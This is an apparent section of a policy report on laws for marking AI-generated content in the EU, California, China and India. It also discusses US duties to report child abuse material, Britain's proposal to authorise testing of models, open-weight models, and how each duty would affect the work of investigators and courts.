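Article 50 requires marks to be effective and robust but doesn't specify a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that its marks meet the legal standard. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

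Signatories must normally mark images, audio and video in two ways, with a signed record attached to the file and a watermark within the content. Plain text cannot carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no watermark. The purported ransom notes in the Guthrie case might have been too short to require one.

The detection requirements are the most useful part for investigators. Signatories must offer a free detection tool, with no limit on volume for police, regulators, media and fact-checkers. The tool must show whether its result comes from a signed record, a watermark or a forensic guess. Users can also download a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check, which would let a fact-checker show months later exactly which file they tested.

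Signatories must also test whether their marks withstand screenshots, compression and attempts to remove or copy them. However, the code sets no maximum error rate, and companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two providers could therefore both comply even if one loses far more marks than the other.

Some large companies had to change more than others to comply. Google and OpenAI were already marking images when Massin (2026) announced that Google was signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice. The law probably required more change for text, which few companies had marked before.

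### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that new models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "grey" or "overcast". A random number normally settles the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Readers see nothing unusual, but a detector with the key can recognise the pattern, as with ChatGPT's mark.

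Marked text is easier to identify when it is longer. In a simplified example, a passage contains 200 choices between two equally good words. Unmarked text would match the key about 100 times, give or take 7. Marked text would match all 200 times, or about 150 times if somebody rewrote half of it, which is still far beyond chance. But an unmarked post with only ten choices would match all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a newsroom that checked 10,000 such posts could expect about ten false alarms. Real passages carry a weaker signal because many words have no equally good alternative.

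Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support the watermark, including several released before August. In six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a software developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The company also attaches signed records to supported files, which anyone can check for free. Only organisations such as regulators, police, media and fact-checkers, plus some businesses, can use the text detector. The code allows this restriction because text marks are less reliable.

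Among other objections, some users feared that watermarking would make the writing worse. Anthropic says that its own tests found no effect, and that users' ratings did not differ significantly when Google put the method into part of its Gemini service. Both companies have an interest in that answer, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts also rejected the complaint.

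Others worried about privacy. Android Authority warned in the headline of *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) that the mark would "follow you around." The mark stays in text that people copy and paste, but Anthropic says it contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe.

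### The complaint that only honest users carry marks

A more serious criticism is that marks burden honest people, while deceivers avoid them. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and a forger can also use a generator that adds no marks. But a statement translated by Claude is marked, because Claude chose every word of the translation, so a refugee's truthful account of an attack could carry the same mark as an invented one.

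The EU's labelling duty is open to the same criticism. It applies to broadcasters, advertisers and other professionals, most of whom have a reputation to protect, and exempts a private person who posts a fake missile strike for fun.

Marks on AI-generated content are unlikely to stop a propaganda unit, but they still catch careless hoaxers and so help clear away pranks. They also have almost no downside for ordinary users if Anthropic is right about quality and price.

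The harm to honest users depends mainly on how others interpret a mark. Anthropic warns that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. An editor who takes "AI" to mean "false" will throw away a refugee's marked account instead of asking for the original statement. Marks could give people who deny real events a new argument unless the organisations that check for marks train their staff to interpret them.

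In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) argues that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference or political division.

### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*. It applies to images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure of the company, system and time of creation, and let users add a visible label. They must also give the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

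California differs from the EU mainly in the duties it will place on platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms in California must check posted files for provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to sign what they record. If platforms comply, more marks will reach the people who need to read them, an outcome that Article 50 only encourages.

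China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public, and must put hidden data in the file. Platforms must check uploads and label them as AI-generated if they contain the hidden data, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares them synthetic, and as suspected AI-generated if neither applies but the platform finds traces of AI. These labels reflect the strength of the evidence better than a single "AI" label, but the third depends on detectors, which make the errors described earlier.

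India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must label the result clearly and, where technically feasible, embed lasting data about its origin. The largest social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and verify the answer with technical checks. Ordinary good-faith editing is exempt, much as it is in Europe.

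| Law | Hidden marks in | Free public detector | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Images, video, audio, text | Yes, under the code, with limits for text | Nothing under Article 50 |
| California | Images, video, audio | Yes | Show provenance data from 2027 |
| China | Images, video, audio, text | No | Check uploads and label them |
| India | Images, video, audio | No | Ask uploaders and verify, if very large |

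The Chinese and Indian rules could cover a fake that a hoaxer posts from home, because the platform must act even if the hoaxer does not. But this shifts work to the platform, and sometimes back to the public when the platform makes a mistake. A label also does not correct a false claim, as the Chongqing bridge video showed.

### Reporting child abuse images in enough detail

An analyst can learn something about a file from its marks, but a detective mostly needs to know who sent it. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. It lists details that would help, such as the user's identity, the location and the image itself, but leaves their inclusion to the company's "sole discretion."

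A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, but there is no comparable penalty for a report that nobody can use. The safest legal course is therefore to report anything doubtful, even if the report contains too little to investigate. Amazon's 1.1 million reports from AI training data, which came without a file or a hash, were an extreme result of these incentives.

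If NCMEC had spent one minute on each of these reports, the total would have been about 18,000 hours, or ten years' work for one person. It probably spent much less, because staff could deal with identical reports in bulk. The example shows why requiring developers to include useful details in reports could save more time than requiring them to mark pictures, at least for this kind of report.

A better duty would require companies to report details they already hold. For an AI service, these could include the account, the prompt, any photograph the user uploaded, and whether the company's own system produced the image. The uploaded photograph matters most because it may show a real child whom the user knows. A rule could also require companies to separate new AI-generated pictures from old pictures in training data, which NCMEC's single "Generative AI" box did not do.

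One serious objection is that a long list of mandatory fields could delay a report about a child in immediate danger. Letting companies send a short first report with the account and location, and the rest within a few days, would mostly solve this. A harder objection to answer is that companies would have to collect and keep more private information, including about people whom a filter had wrongly flagged. This is a reason to require only details that the company already has.

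### Britain's permission to test models

If a developer tests whether a model can produce child abuse images and it does, the test has created an illegal picture. British law has no general exception for good intentions, so developers have had to test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model refuses certain prompts. Watchdogs such as the IWF have seen the pictures only after offenders made them.

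In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models under strict conditions. Testing would be voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results could decline to test. The plan also helps only those whom ministers have authorised, and it is unclear whether any of them has begun work.

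Even if testers make 1,000 attempts and the model never produces an abuse image, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 3,000 images. Testers are likely to learn more when the model does produce an abuse image, because the developer can then find out which training data or missing filter made it possible.

The work would also fall on the IWF's small group of analysts, who have the experience to judge such pictures but also review real reports. Taking an hour from that review to test a model would be worthwhile if it prevented hundreds of new images, but not if the developer ignored the finding.

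### Open-weight models

All these duties work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, where it can add marks, keep records and notice abuse. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the model files for anyone to download and run privately.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output as AI-generated, and the European Commission confirms that this includes providers of open-source systems. But the article applies to complete systems and does not explicitly cover models, so a company that publishes only the model files may have no duty to mark, while a company that builds an app on them does. Someone who runs the files at home for private use does not have to label the result.

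Even a model with built-in marks may lose them. The program that attaches a signed record is usually separate from the model, so a user can leave it out. Signing on a home computer also requires keeping the private key there, where the user might copy it. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that secure signing may be impossible on such a computer, and they encourage developers to apply watermarks at the model level, as the model generates its output. Signatories must generally forbid users to tamper with signed records, but for open-source releases they need only advise against it in the documentation.

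From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer generators for download from knowingly distributing one that fails to add the hidden disclosure. This could make such generators harder for casual users to find, but it will do little about copies that people already have or sites beyond California's reach.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. However, a test covers only the released version. Offenders have retrained image generators on pictures of particular victims, and a model that passed every test could fail after such retraining. Reporting helps least, because a developer cannot report output it never sees.

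### What each duty would do for each queue

The table applies the four duties to the four kinds of work described in earlier sections. "Reporting" means a duty to include useful details, which American law does not yet impose. "Testing" includes British tests for child abuse images and the tests of marks that the EU code requires before release. Where the last column gives a count, it is the number of cases, and nobody has timed the work.

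| Duty | Queue | Work saved | New work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Victim identification | Companies can label some AI files before reporting them | Checking marked files for real children | Inferred |
| Marking | Emergency crews | Some visits to invented emergencies | Checking whether a mark comes from a harmless edit | Inferred |
| Marking | Fact-checkers | Some searches for flaws and originals | Explaining marks on pictures of real events | Count: marks or labels helped in 36 of 112 checks |
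| Marking | Courts | Some expert examinations | Disputes about marked but genuine recordings | Inferred |
| Detection tool | Victim identification | Faster sorting of unmatched files | Arranging a lawful way to check abuse images | Inferred |
| Detection tool | Emergency crews | Some calls, if the public checks first | Correcting people who take "no mark" as proof | Inferred |
| Detection tool | Fact-checkers | Trying several companies' tools on each clip | Resolving results that conflict | Count: only SynthID could read the mark in 13 checks |
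| Detection tool | Courts | Some fees for people who cannot afford an expert | Explaining the result to a judge | Inferred |
| Reporting | Victim identification | Tracing users and locations | Gathering and reading the details | Count: 1.1 million Amazon reports were unusable |
| Reporting | Emergency crews | Finding a child in immediate danger | Checking more urgent leads | Inferred |
| Reporting | Fact-checkers | None | None | Inferred from the duty's scope |
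| Reporting | Courts | Some work to prove who sent a file | Storing and disclosing records | Inferred |
| Testing | Victim identification | Sorting images that a safer model would not make | Reviewing the test images | Inferred |
| Testing | Emergency crews | Some wrong readings of marks | Learning what the tests covered | Inferred |
| Testing | Fact-checkers | Some repeat checks of unreliable marks | Comparing companies' different tests | Inferred |
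| Testing | Courts | Some disputes about a tool's error rate | Arguing whether the test fits the exhibit | Inferred |

Detailed reporting looks the most valuable for identifying victims, because a name or location helps whether the picture is a photograph, an edit or wholly synthetic. Detection tools can be hard for police to use, because the code lets companies choose to offer them only as an online service, and police cannot casually upload abuse images to a company's computers. Software that runs inside a police network would avoid this problem, and the Commission prefers it, but providers do not yet have to supply it for watermarks.

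For emergency crews, the value of a mark depends heavily on how often one is found in genuine pictures. In the Lancaster example, controllers started with a 5% chance of real damage and needed to inspect if the chance was above 0.1%. If half of fake pictures carry a readable mark, and the detector wrongly finds one in only 0.1% of genuine pictures, finding a mark would lower the chance of damage to about 0.01%, and controllers could leave the trains running. But if 2% of genuine pictures carry a mark because somebody sharpened them with AI, the chance would fall only to about 0.2%, and controllers would still have to send engineers.

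The EU's exemption for minor edits is useful because it keeps marks off some pictures of real damage. But the exemption is optional, so a provider that finds it simpler to mark every file can do so, which would make its marks less useful to a railway controller.

Fact-checkers probably gain most from the requirement that detectors work together by February 2027. In the earlier calculation, 80% of fakes started with a mark, 90% of marks survived and the office could read 70% of those. At those rates, staff would reach about 183 real items in the 10,000-item queue. If shared detection let them read every surviving mark, they would reach about 284. But if half the makers of marked fakes then switched to unmarked open-weight models, staff would reach only about 148, so the gain could disappear even if every company obeyed the law.

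In court, a free detection tool could help people who cannot pay an expert. In the earlier example, five fakes reached the jury because the opponents had no money and no specific evidence. If two of those fakes carried readable marks, and the judge accepted the marks as enough to start an inquiry, the opponents could challenge them at no cost. But suppose five of the 90 genuine recordings also carried marks because somebody had used AI to remove background noise. If their owners each had to pay $10,000 for an examination, proponents' total spending would double from $50,000 to $100,000. A judge could avoid most of this added expense by first asking what the AI tool did and whether the unedited recording still exists.
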